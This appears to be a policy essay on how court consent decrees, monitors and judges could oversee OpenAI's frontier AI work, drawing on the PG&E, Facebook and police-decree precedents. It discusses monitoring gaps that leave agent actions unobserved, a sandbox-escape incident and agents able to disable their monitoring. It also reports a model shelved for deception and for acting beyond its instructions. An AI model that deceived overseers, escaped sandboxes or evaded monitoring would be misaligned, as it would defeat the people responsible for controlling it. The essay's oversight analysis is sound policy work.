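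Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A decree could require OpenAI and the monitor to record both times. If releases came every 26 days and each check took 40 days, a monitor checking one release at a time would finish only three checks while OpenAI made five releases. The judge would then have evidence that the monitor needed more staff or that releases needed to slow down. OpenAI could shorten the recorded checking time by making checks less thorough, so the monitor should decide when a check is complete.

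### Changing the decree itself

For changes that the decree didn't let the parties make on their own, they could agree on an amendment and ask the judge to approve it. If they disagreed, a federal judge would apply the Supreme Court's test from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*.

The *Rufo* case began with terrible conditions in a Boston jail. In 1979 local officials agreed to a decree that provided for a new jail with one person in each cell. The number of inmates then grew faster than projected, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells. The lower courts refused, relying on an older standard that required a party to show "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions."

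In 1992 the Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test. A party that wants to change a decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that its proposed change is suitably tailored to the new circumstances. A change in the facts may be enough if it makes compliance much harder, if unexpected obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree as written would harm the public interest. But a party ordinarily can't rely on events it anticipated when it agreed to the decree.

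The rule against modifying a decree because of changes the parties anticipated could be a problem for AI. If California and OpenAI signed a decree in 2027, both would expect OpenAI's models to improve quickly. If California later asked for stronger monitoring because the models had improved, OpenAI could answer that the state had anticipated this. California could give the same answer if OpenAI asked for weaker monitoring because the number of agents had grown tenfold. The decree should therefore state which developments the parties expect and how its terms will change in response. It should also state that the parties don't claim to know how hard future models will be to oversee.

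*Rufo* was about a jail, but federal courts have also used its test in commercial cases. Kollar-Kotelly applied it when she extended the Microsoft decree. The states filed their requests in the fall of 2007, and she decided at the end of January, after temporarily extending the decree. Three or four months is fast for a contested request of this kind. The jail dispute took two and a half years to get through the Supreme Court, which then sent it back to the trial judge.

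California's test for changing a final injunction is similar but gives judges more discretion. A judge can modify one if the facts have materially changed, if the law has changed, or if modification would serve the "ends of justice." The last ground could help a state whose decree had failed to anticipate a new kind of AI system, or OpenAI if the decree turned out to impose heavy burdens for little benefit. Other states have their own rules, so a joint settlement should include the same procedure for changes in every state's judgment.

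A contested change to the decree would probably take months anywhere, so the parties should leave as little as possible to that process. They could put tests, thresholds and reporting formats in a technical appendix that the monitor can update after hearing from both sides. The judge would have to approve the limits of that power at the start, and either side could appeal an update to a referee. The main obligations would have to stay in the decree, because judges are likely to be wary of letting a monitor rewrite a company's legal duties.

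### One new model under two kinds of review

The illustrative timeline below assumes that OpenAI's agents take 100 million actions a month and that a monitor has just confirmed that the company's monitoring software covers 99.6% of them. Two months later, OpenAI starts using a new model internally. It runs on a different kind of computing job, which the software doesn't recognize, so 5% of all agents' actions go unmonitored.

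Under quarterly review, the monitor collects two months of records before the first report and three months of records before each later one. The monitor then needs another month to analyze them and write the report. Under continuous review, the monitor works at OpenAI and gets advance notice of new models.

| Day | Quarterly review | Continuous review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor reports 99.6% coverage | The monitor reports 99.6% coverage |
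| 30 | The monitor doesn't know about the new model | OpenAI gives notice, and the monitor starts testing checkpoints |
| 60 | OpenAI starts using the model, and the gap opens | OpenAI starts using the model, and the gap opens |
| 67 | The gap remains open | The monitor finds the gap by comparing monitoring logs with computing records |
| 74 | The gap remains open | OpenAI closes the gap, and the monitor confirms the repair |
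| 80 | OpenAI releases the model with the internal gap still open | OpenAI releases the model |
| 90 | The next report uses records up to day 60 and misses the gap | The next report describes the gap and the repair |
| 155 | The monitor finds the gap in the next set of records | The monitor is checking later models |
| 162 | OpenAI closes the gap | |
| 180 | The monitor's report describes the gap | |

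Under quarterly review, the gap lasts 102 days and about 17 million actions go unmonitored. The day 90 report is accurate about the records it covers, but readers could easily take it as reassurance about the new model. At OpenAI's recent pace, the company would make about three more releases between day 80 and the repair.

Continuous review shortens the gap to 14 days and about 2.3 million actions. A quarterly monitor could come close to this if OpenAI had to report any new internal deployment immediately and the monitor visited within ten days. That would cost much less than a permanent team. But if OpenAI treated the new model as a minor update and didn't report it, the monitor would still not find the gap until day 155.

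Even 14 days is much longer than the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days. So the decree should also deny internet access and administrator rights to agents working on a new kind of computing job until the monitor has confirmed that the monitoring works. In this example, OpenAI would lose two weeks of full use of its new model and would have a strong incentive to fix the monitoring before day 60.

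## What happens when the monitor finds a violation

If a monitor found a gap like the one in the timeline above, OpenAI would probably close it, because a company under a decree gains little by defending broken monitoring. The harder case is if OpenAI denies the violation, or admits it but doesn't want to delay a launch to fix it. The monitor can then usually only recommend a correction and, if OpenAI refuses, tell the state and the judge.

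A few decrees have given outsiders more power, such as a 1989 decree that let court-appointed officers expel corrupt members of the Teamsters union. But companies can normally dispute a monitor's recommendations. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told federal prosecutors not to assume that a company that disputes a recommendation is neglecting its problems. The same approach makes sense for AI, since OpenAI's engineers will sometimes know that a proposed repair would break something else.

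Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with banking, where a supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. Supervisors rarely need to issue the order, but banks take warnings seriously because they know an order could follow. How seriously a developer took a court monitor's warnings would likewise depend on how soon a judge could issue an order.

### From a finding to an order

In the earlier example, OpenAI monitored 97% of agents' actions instead of the required 99.5%. The times below assume that OpenAI disputes the count, and are illustrative but realistic for such a dispute in a California court.

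| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The monitor sends OpenAI and the state its evidence and identifies the clause | 1 week |
| Time to cure | OpenAI fixes the problem or explains why there isn't one | 30 days |
| Dispute resolution | The two sides' lawyers negotiate, perhaps with a mediator | 30 days |
| Report to the court | The monitor files its finding and OpenAI's reply | 2 weeks |
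| Motion to enforce | The state asks for an order, and both sides file arguments and expert statements | 5 weeks |
| Hearing | The parties wait for a date, and the judge then hears the arguments | 2 months |
| Order | The judge rules | 1 month |
| Appeal | A higher court reviews the order | 1 year or more |

Even without the appeal, this takes almost seven months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about eight releases in that time.

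Some disputes take much longer. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later entered the Meta settlement, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways to pay. She based the order on California's Unfair Competition Law. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple began charging a commission of up to 27% on those outside purchases. In March, Epic, which had brought the lawsuit, asked the judge to enforce the order. She held Apple in contempt more than 13 months later. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, but ruled that she had gone too far by banning the commission entirely.

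Judges can act within days in an emergency. If an agent had administrator access to OpenAI's systems and the company wouldn't shut the agent down, the state could ask for a temporary order the next day. The state would have to show that serious harm was likely before a normal hearing, which would be difficult if the only problem were a 2.5-point shortfall in monitoring.

The type of order also affects how soon a company must comply. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order that requires a company to do something, but not one that forbids it from doing something. By appealing, OpenAI could postpone an order to rebuild its sandbox, but probably not an order to stop running cyber evaluations in it. The state would therefore have good reason to ask for prohibitions, though it couldn't rely on simply wording a requirement as a prohibition, because courts also look at an order's effect.

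### Contempt and the "fair ground of doubt"

A federal judge could hold OpenAI in civil contempt only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had disobeyed a specific order. The state wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to disobey. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had been unable to comply.

The Supreme Court restated another limit in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). Bradley Taggart filed for bankruptcy while an Oregon company he partly owned and its other owners were suing him. The bankruptcy court issued an order releasing him from his earlier debts, but his opponents then tried to make him pay their legal fees. The court held them in contempt under a strict standard that did not excuse honest mistakes. An appeals court excused them because they sincerely believed they were obeying the order.

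The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. A court can hold a party in contempt if there is "no objectively reasonable basis" for thinking the conduct was lawful (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Taggart v. Lorenzen*, 2019), but shouldn't if there is a "fair ground of doubt." McCarter & English's *Creditors may be held in contempt for violating a bankruptcy discharge order* notes that the Court drew on cases from outside bankruptcy, and federal courts have since applied the test to other kinds of orders.

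This test would make it hard to use contempt in a dispute about whether a safeguard is good enough. Suppose a decree requires a sandbox "adequate to contain" each model, and the monitor's specialists break out in four of 200 attempts. OpenAI's expert replies that the specialists used knowledge no model has, and that the company's monitoring would have stopped all four escapes. The judge might find the monitor more convincing and still think OpenAI had a reasonable argument. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, so it could probably have avoided contempt there too. A decree that required OpenAI to stop cyber evaluations after more than one escape in 200 attempts would leave much less to argue about.

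Before seeking contempt, the state could ask the judge to interpret the decree and order OpenAI to fix the sandbox, without punishing the company for what it had already done. If OpenAI disobeyed that more specific order, it would have trouble claiming doubt about what the court required. But this approach could require two rounds of litigation over a model that OpenAI might replace before the first round ended.

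Internal records can also weaken a company's claim that it misunderstood the order. Apple's documents helped convince Gonzalez Rogers that the company had deliberately evaded her order, and under *Taggart*, judges may consider bad faith. If an engineer had warned a manager that the sandbox didn't meet the decree, that message might matter more than either side's expert testimony.

State courts have their own rules. California treats punishment for contempt much like a criminal case, so the state would have to prove a willful violation beyond a reasonable doubt. The usual maximum fine is only $1,000 per act. California's Unfair Competition Law also allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, or for each day the violation continues. In Florida, a judge who uses a fine to force compliance must let the company avoid it by complying.

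The total would depend on how a judge counted violations, as with the penalties California is already seeking. The Hugging Face attack fell on three or four days, so the penalty would be no more than $24,000 if the judge counted by day. It would be $102 million if the judge counted each of the agents' roughly 17,000 actions. But the state would first have to prove that OpenAI had intentionally violated an order, which would be very hard if nobody at the company knew about the escape.

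### What a fine would have to cost

The parties could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting penalties in the decree, as federal environmental decrees often do. The state could then collect a fixed sum for each day of violation without proving contempt. However, OpenAI might choose to pay the penalties rather than comply.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $30 million a day, and OpenAI could launch it 60 days early by skipping a required test. The early launch would bring in $1.8 billion.

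| Daily penalty | Total for 60 days | Share of the extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 (California's maximum, counted by day) | $360,000 | 0.02% |
| $1 million | $60 million | 3% |
| $10 million | $600 million | 33% |
| $30 million | $1.8 billion | 100% |

Revenue overstates what OpenAI would gain, because running the model costs money. If those costs took two-thirds of the revenue, a $10 million daily penalty would cancel the profit. But if OpenAI thought it had an even chance of getting away with the violation, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Beating a competitor to market could also be worth more than 60 days of sales.

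A judge can make a fine grow until the company complies. In 2023, when Twitter was late in obeying a search warrant, a federal judge set a daily fine that started at $50,000 and doubled every day. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. In the example above, the same fine would first exceed the extra revenue on the 13th day.

Fines for past violations are harder to impose. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out more than $50 million in contempt fines against a union that had violated a complicated order during a strike. It held that such fines were criminal and required a jury trial. If OpenAI agreed to a penalty in the decree, that would probably avoid the problem, but the company could still argue that a very large sum was not reasonably related to the harm.

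A judge could instead extend the monitor's term, as in the Microsoft case. An extension makes stalling less attractive, but it doesn't protect anyone from a model due out next week. New duties can be more useful. The judge overseeing the utility PG&E's criminal probation added duties to prevent wildfires, and after an escape, a judge could similarly require a person to approve each agent's use of administrator rights. But the judge would have to know which duty would help, and OpenAI could object that it had never agreed to it.

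### Holding back a model

A release hold would prevent an early launch directly, so nobody would have to estimate how large a fine would deter it. The simplest hold would last only until testing was complete, and it wouldn't require accusing the developer of wrongdoing. A stronger version would let the monitor impose a hold after finding a serious danger, such as an agent that could turn off the systems monitoring it.

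Rosenbacke and colleagues think any power to stop a developer should come with rules on the evidence required and how long the stop can last. They propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and a public record of anyone who overrides the stop. They also propose reviewing decisions not to act, because a supervisor can have strong powers and never use them. Under a decree, the monitor could impose a stop of five working days, which the judge could extend after hearing from OpenAI.

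The parties can't make a judge rule by a certain date, so the decree should say what happens if the ruling is late. OpenAI would benefit from delay if the hold expired before the ruling, but a weak finding could block a model for months if the hold continued indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would let OpenAI release the model to a small group of approved customers after ten days while the judge considered the dispute.

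The federal government tried something similar without a court. On June 26, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that security concerns had led the Trump administration to ask OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI released the model on July 9. An informal request can work much faster than a motion, but it depends on the company's cooperation, and officials don't have to explain what would satisfy them.

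A hold is easy to lift if the condition is a completed test, because the monitor can check the results, but much harder if OpenAI has to prove that the model is safe. OpenAI calls a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a model's risks, "an aspirational north star" because it is hard to make one rigorous. A judge shouldn't make a release depend on a standard that nobody yet knows how to meet. It would be better for the monitor to repeat the test that revealed the problem, add versions OpenAI hasn't seen, and confirm that the repair works.

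A hold can also keep a useful model from people who need it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that during testing, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. Keeping such a model from security teams for 60 days could leave other flaws unfixed. Giving those teams early access would reduce this risk, and OpenAI planned a limited release of this kind for Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

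The competitive disadvantage is harder to reduce. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing its training and evaluations had put it at a disadvantage. When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behavior that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If OpenAI's customers moved to a competitor whose model was no safer, a hold would cost OpenAI money without making the public much safer.

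Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that stops on training and release take effect only after enough developers have agreed to them. In a decree with OpenAI alone, that condition might never be met, so the hold might never begin. The case for a hold is strongest when the danger comes from something particular to OpenAI, such as a faulty sandbox, because a competitor's launch wouldn't create the same danger.

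A hold should also cover internal deployment, or OpenAI could keep using a dangerous model inside the company while its public release was on hold. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use," which a decree could make mandatory. The decree would also have to cover OpenAI's affiliates, since Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer facing an expensive stop might restructure or move the work abroad.

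### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI can stop a launch much faster than a court can. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

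OpenAI didn't have to prove any of this to a judge. It could act on its own researchers' concerns even if another expert might have disagreed. To get the same result from a court, a state would have needed a decree that set a limit on deception and evidence that the model had exceeded it.

The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of a planned launch. Having other models to sell may have made the decision easier. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day and another Astra model 50 days after confirming the cancellation. Florida asked for its injunction on the day the news came out, so the motion probably didn't cause the decision, though OpenAI had been defending Florida's lawsuit since June.

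OpenAI also decides when its own holds end. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on August 28, after adding new security requirements. On September 1 it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. An outsider who learned of that judgment from the announcement would have had two days to challenge it before the release began. A decree could require OpenAI to give the monitor the supporting test results two weeks before a release.

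### Should a judge decide?

A judge has no financial interest in the release, can require testimony under oath, and has to hear both sides. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, but its members are the company's own directors. Judges already decide difficult technical questions in patent and drug cases with the help of experts, and a higher court can correct their mistakes.

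A judge who has never worked on AI would have to choose between experts whose disagreement might depend on how a model behaved in a few unusual tests. Some judges might be too cautious because of how visible their mistakes would be. Everyone would know who had allowed a release if people died, but if a hold delayed a useful security tool, few of the people it would have protected would ever know. Other judges might defer to the company because it understood the technology better.

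A dispute over Monsanto's genetically engineered alfalfa shows how a hold can be too broad. In 2007 a federal judge stopped almost all new planting of the crop until the Agriculture Department finished an environmental study. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that he had gone too far, partly because he had barred the department from allowing even limited planting with safeguards. The department didn't finish the study until December 2010, so the hold kept farmers from planting new fields for almost four years.

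Judges would be better at deciding whether OpenAI had met a condition in the decree than whether a model was safe in general. They could keep a dangerous agent offline for a few days while experts examined it. For harder questions, a judge could appoint an independent expert to explain where the two sides disagreed and what further test might settle the dispute.

### How oversight can end early

A company that wants to end a decree early has to persuade a judge, but the government enforcing the decree can also change its mind.

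In early 2025 the Justice Department's new leaders began reviewing monitorships they had inherited. Companies had been pressing the department to remove their monitors (Prentice and Lynch, 2025, *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say*). Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* reports that officials told monitors to stop working and questioned them about their budgets. Officials then met separately with the companies and the monitors to hear arguments for and against continuing the monitorships.

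The department had already ended two monitorships at Glencore, a mining and trading company convicted of bribery and market manipulation. *Glencore compliance monitorships ended early by DOJ* (Nicodemus) reports that both ended more than a year early and suggests that the company may have met certain compliance targets. Prosecutors didn't need to prove that to anyone, because the plea agreement gave them "sole discretion" to stop, according to their statement quoted in *DOJ cuts short oversight of energy behemoth Glencore in bribery case* (Northey, 2025).

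The department kept the recently appointed monitor at TD Bank, and some others were still working six months after Galeotti's May 2025 memorandum. In it, Galeotti told prosecutors to impose a monitor only when the benefits outweighed the cost, to consider whether another regulator could do the job, and to cap the monitor's hourly rates. Those are reasonable rules for appointing a monitor. Reviewing existing monitorships is riskier, because a company that expects a review has a reason to delay its reforms and lobby instead.

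A consent decree would give OpenAI's monitor more protection, since ending the decree early would normally require a judge's approval. But judges rarely keep a case going when both sides want to end it. Minneapolis signed a decree on policing with the Justice Department in January 2025, but the judge hadn't entered it when the department asked to drop the case in May. He dismissed the case within a week. A state court still enforces the city's separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights agency.

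OpenAI's decree would therefore be safer if several states signed it and each could enforce it alone. Oversight could then continue even if a new attorney general in California lost interest. The decree could also bar OpenAI from asking to end it until the monitor had confirmed two years of compliance. The monitor should keep working until the judge rules on any such request. If the monitor had to stop during a three-month review, OpenAI could release three or four models before the judge ruled.

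## Whether past monitorships changed conduct

Keeping a monitor at OpenAI for a full term makes sense only if monitors change what companies do. Courts and prosecutors have appointed monitors for decades, but there is little good evidence that monitors have this effect.

It is hard to tell whether monitors changed conduct by comparing monitored companies with similar unmonitored ones, because judges and prosecutors appoint monitors for companies with bad records, often soon after a disaster. Such a company would probably improve somewhat without a monitor, because more ordinary years tend to follow unusually bad ones and because lawsuits, regulators and new managers are also pushing it to change. It could also improve a great deal and still look worse than its competitors because it started so far behind.

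Researchers can't read most monitors' reports because prosecutors and agencies usually keep them confidential, as happened with the HSBC report. The end of a monitorship is also weak evidence that a company's conduct changed. A company can complete one by doing what the order required, such as the antitrust training that Apple's monitor reviewed, without anyone measuring whether it now breaks the law less often.

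### PG&E on probation

The closest example of a judge and monitor overseeing dangerous technical work is the criminal probation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) from 2017 to 2022. PG&E supplies power to 16 million people in northern California. Because the probation followed a jury conviction rather than a consent decree, Judge William Alsup could add new duties without the company's agreement. A judge usually couldn't do that under a consent decree with OpenAI.

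A PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in September 2010, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. Dalton (2022), in *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*, reports that a jury convicted PG&E of six felonies in 2016 and that its five-year probation began in January 2017. One of the felonies was obstructing the federal investigation of the explosion. The monitor was Mark Filip, a former federal judge who worked at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Outside safety experts helped him.

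The monitor started with PG&E's gas business, for which the court had set 15 technical requirements. Some were easy to check, such as the requirement to pressure-test at least 500 miles of pipeline in two years. The monitor's team attended several tests and reviewed the results before confirming that PG&E had tested 540 miles. In his final report, which Alsup attached to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021), Filip described substantial improvement in gas safety. No gas pipeline explosion had killed or injured a PG&E customer since 2010. That is encouraging, but PG&E began some of the reforms before it had a monitor, and explosions like the one in San Bruno are so rare that eleven years without another could be luck.

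The monitor's job didn't include power lines at first. In October 2017, fires that state investigators attributed to PG&E's equipment killed 22 people. In November 2018, a worn hook on a transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 84 people and destroyed the town of Paradise. Alsup then extended the monitor's work to wildfire prevention. In April 2019 he ordered PG&E to obey the laws on keeping trees away from power lines, meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan and keep accurate records. He barred the company from paying dividends until it complied with the tree rules. He also told the monitor to make regular, unannounced inspections and question workers in the field.

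### What the field inspections found

In the summer of 2019, the monitor's team inspected about 130 miles of power line where PG&E's contractors had supposedly finished "enhanced" tree work. More than half of the segments fell short of PG&E's own standard. Courthouse News reports that the team identified 3,280 potentially dangerous trees that the contractors appeared to have missed, and that retraining them had made little difference. One tree had singed leaves and stood within inches of a high-voltage wire, although a contractor had recorded the work on it as complete five months earlier.

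PG&E then rewrote its instructions and training. The table shows how some of the monitor's measurements changed afterward.

| Measure | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees that met the enhanced standard | 98.6% (fall only) | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Enhanced tree work done in the riskiest tenth of the area | 18.6% | 6.3% | Over 80% |
| Poles and similar structures with problems that PG&E's inspectors had missed | 12% | 48% (small sample) | 27% |
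| Miles of line that PG&E aimed to rebuild or strengthen | 150 | 220 | 180 |

The 99.5% for trees happens to match the threshold in the illustrative clause on agent monitoring. Filip still considered the result inadequate. He estimated that PG&E's routine and enhanced work together had missed about 60,000 trees across all the high-risk areas in 2021, and any one of them could start a fire.

The second row is the best evidence that the monitor changed something important. PG&E had been meeting its mileage targets by working mostly in places where its own risk model predicted less danger. In October 2020 the monitor told Alsup that the findings "strongly suggest" PG&E had put its targets ahead of reducing risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020). That fall, PG&E's new chief risk officer set up a committee to direct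 the work to the most dangerous lines, and the next year most of the work was done there. The officer might have done this anyway, but the monitor had raised the problem with both the company and the judge.

Other work went badly. Inspectors missed problems on a larger share of poles in 2021 than in 2019, and PG&E had a backlog of more than 500,000 repairs that would have cost over $3 billion. In June 2021 a rotten crossarm on a pole broke and started a small fire. PG&E had known about the crossarm since August 2019 and had set a February 2020 deadline for fixing it.

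PG&E had also planned to strengthen 600 miles of line a year from 2020 to 2022, but it lowered its targets with the state regulator's approval. It would have missed even the lower target for 2020 if it hadn't counted lines it was rebuilding after wildfires, including the Camp Fire. Alsup had ordered PG&E to meet the targets in its plan, so the company could make the order easier to obey by changing the plan. A decree that bound OpenAI to a safety framework it could freely revise would have the same weakness.

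### Alsup's verdict

After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed that PG&E cut power before windstorms to any line with dangerous trees nearby. PG&E objected strongly, and he decided not to order it. The company later started its own shutoff program. By Alsup's account, the lines that carry power to neighborhoods started no fires in 2019, despite severe windstorms. Customers complained about the outages, so PG&E loosened its criteria. In September 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

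The Dixie Fire of July 2021 began with a more basic failure. PG&E learned at dawn that two customers on a remote line had lost power, but its worker took more than nine hours to reach the cause, a tree leaning on a live wire. By then a fire had started. The only other customer still getting power from the line had batteries, so PG&E could have switched off the whole line that morning without inconveniencing anyone.

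Alsup wrote "I must acknowledge failure" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), published a few days before the probation ended. He counted at least 31 wildfires during the probation, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and killed 113 people. He thought PG&E relied too much on contractors to find dangerous trees and was too determined to keep the power on. In 2020 he had made the company hire about 30 inspectors of its own, and he now regretted not requiring more. ABC10 reports that he had invited federal prosecutors to ask for an extension, but they declined.

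The death toll and the burned area are both poor measures of the monitor's work, because one or two fires dominate each total. The monitor lists 113 victims, but two of them died in a 2015 fire, before the probation began. Of the other 111, 106 died before Alsup extended the monitorship to wildfires, which makes the wildfire monitoring look successful. It looks useless if measured by acres burned, because the Dixie Fire, near the end of the probation, accounts for almost two-thirds of the total.

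It is hard to say what would have happened without the court. PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) says its discussions with Alsup led to "numerous concrete actions" that made its system safer. The company also argues that its task was getting harder because high-risk areas had grown from about 15% of its territory in 2012 to more than half. There might have been more fires if nobody had been inspecting PG&E's work.

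On the other hand, PG&E says it made one of its most effective changes on its own. Two weeks after the Dixie Fire started, it began adjusting its equipment to cut the power faster when something touched a line. The company reports that fires on those lines then fell about 80% from the average of the previous three years. San Diego's electric utility, which had no federal monitor, was shutting off lines in dangerous winds years before PG&E did. PG&E was also going through bankruptcy, criminal prosecutions and much closer state regulation, any of which could have forced it to improve. The monitor probably improved PG&E's tree work and directed it to more dangerous places sooner, but there isn't enough evidence to say that this prevented a major fire.

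Monitoring of PG&E continued after its probation ended. California's utilities regulator approved its own safety monitor, proposed in CPUC's *Resolution M-4855* (2021). PG&E also accepted a monitor in April 2022, after the Dixie Fire, under a stipulated judgment in state court, as FEP's *Sonoma Second Annual Compliance Report* (2024) explains. California could use the same kind of judgment with OpenAI. In the first year, the monitor under PG&E's judgment found 14 deficiencies in the company's inspections of local power lines in Sonoma County. But on the basic question of whether PG&E had inspected every pole it promised to, the *Sonoma Annual Compliance Report* (2023) gives the company's own confirmation and its agreement to provide the data within 30 days.

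### Facebook's assessors

Relying on a company's word had already failed at Facebook. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order against the company for misleading users about privacy. This was an agency order, not a court monitorship. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program every two years.

Each assessment started from a description of the program by Facebook's managers. Facebook (2018) told the FTC that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined the program. PwC's job was to check whether those controls were in place and working. This is a normal way to audit a company, but if the managers' description left out a risk, PwC could find every control working without ever examining that risk.

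Starting in 2014, a researcher's personality quiz collected data from the people who took it and from their Facebook friends. The researcher passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook eventually estimated that up to 87 million users were affected. It learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 but didn't tell the public.

PwC's next report, which covered the two years to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018). EPIC, a privacy group, had obtained a redacted copy. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge* quotes the rest of PwC's sentence, which limits the opinion to the program "set forth in Management's Assertion." The redacted report doesn't show whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC may have been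 right about the 61 controls, but its report falsely reassured the FTC, which needed to know whether outsiders were misusing Facebook's data.

In its first report, in 2013, PwC warned that Facebook had shown little evidence of checking what phone makers said about their handling of user data, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. PwC still judged the program favorably overall. It was more critical in 2019, after the scandal, when it found that Facebook had mismanaged its required privacy training (The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*).

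In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC alleged, among other things, that the company had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules (FTC, 2019). Under the new order, the FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently instead of relying mainly on managers' statements.

An assessor using the old method at OpenAI in 2026 could have made a similar mistake. The assessor could have confirmed that the company's monitoring software worked wherever it was running, but not learned that it didn't cover the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

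### Research on police decrees

Researchers have much better data on police departments than on companies. Under a 1994 law, the US Justice Department can investigate a police department for a pattern of unconstitutional conduct. *The Justice Department’s Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017* (Walker, 2021) counts 69 investigations and 40 settlements, half of them decrees that a court could enforce. Monitors' reports on these decrees are public, and stops, lawsuits and deaths are common enough to count. Even so, Walker found no study of the program's full effect on any one department. He also notes that the Justice Department accepts 95% compliance with the reforms as full compliance, and that some departments have regressed afterward.

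The study most relevant to court monitors is Goh (2020), which analyzed deaths caused by police in more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016. The federal government had intervened in 36 of them. Deaths fell by 29% in departments with a decree and a court-appointed monitor, but didn't change significantly in those with a decree but no monitor. In departments that received only a letter of advice, deaths rose by 85%.

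These figures come from a few dozen departments in several small groups, so the case for court monitors is weaker than it seems. A significant change in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the monitors caused the difference. Considering all the decrees together, Goh found little evidence that they reduced killings.

Walker's account gives some support to the idea that enforcement matters. Under President George W. Bush, the Justice Department stopped seeking new decrees and sent letters of advice instead, including to Miami and Cleveland. Abuses in both cities later got worse, or investigators had missed them the first time, and the department returned to obtain stronger agreements. The comparison covers only two cities, but it is more useful than most because the choice to send a letter depended partly on who was president, not only on how badly the police behaved.

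Civil rights suits also fell modestly after federal intervention in the 23 places studied in *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation* (Powell, Meitl and Worrall, 2017). *Federal Consent Decrees* (Improving Police, 2017) reports that the risk of a suit fell by as much as 36%, usually while the decree was in force. Victims may sue less often for reasons unrelated to police conduct, and the benefit may fade once the monitor leaves.

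Other researchers have asked whether oversight makes the police less effective. In *Policing the Police*, Devi and Fryer found that crime fell on average after investigations that didn't follow a widely publicized killing, but rose sharply after those that did. They attribute almost 900 additional homicides and 34,000 additional felonies to the investigations that followed such killings, according to a 2020 post, also titled *Policing the Police*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Public anger before the investigations could explain some of the increase, because officers may have pulled back in response to protests as well as to federal scrutiny.

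Seattle is a cleaner test because the 2011 investigation of its police caused relatively little public outrage. In *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, Campbell (2025) compared neighborhoods within Seattle, and the city with other cities. During the investigation, officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative and wrote arrest reports that were 26% longer. Serious crime didn't detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2–3%. Both changes in policing began before Seattle had a decree or a monitor, so a study that credited the decree with every change after 2011 would have exaggerated the decree's effect.

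Chicago's police have been under a consent decree with a court-appointed monitor since 2019. The conservative Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* concludes that the decree and monitor haven't had an appreciable effect on how the police behave. The decree was still in progress at the time of the study, but this conclusion is a reason not to assume that a monitor and a judge are enough to change conduct.

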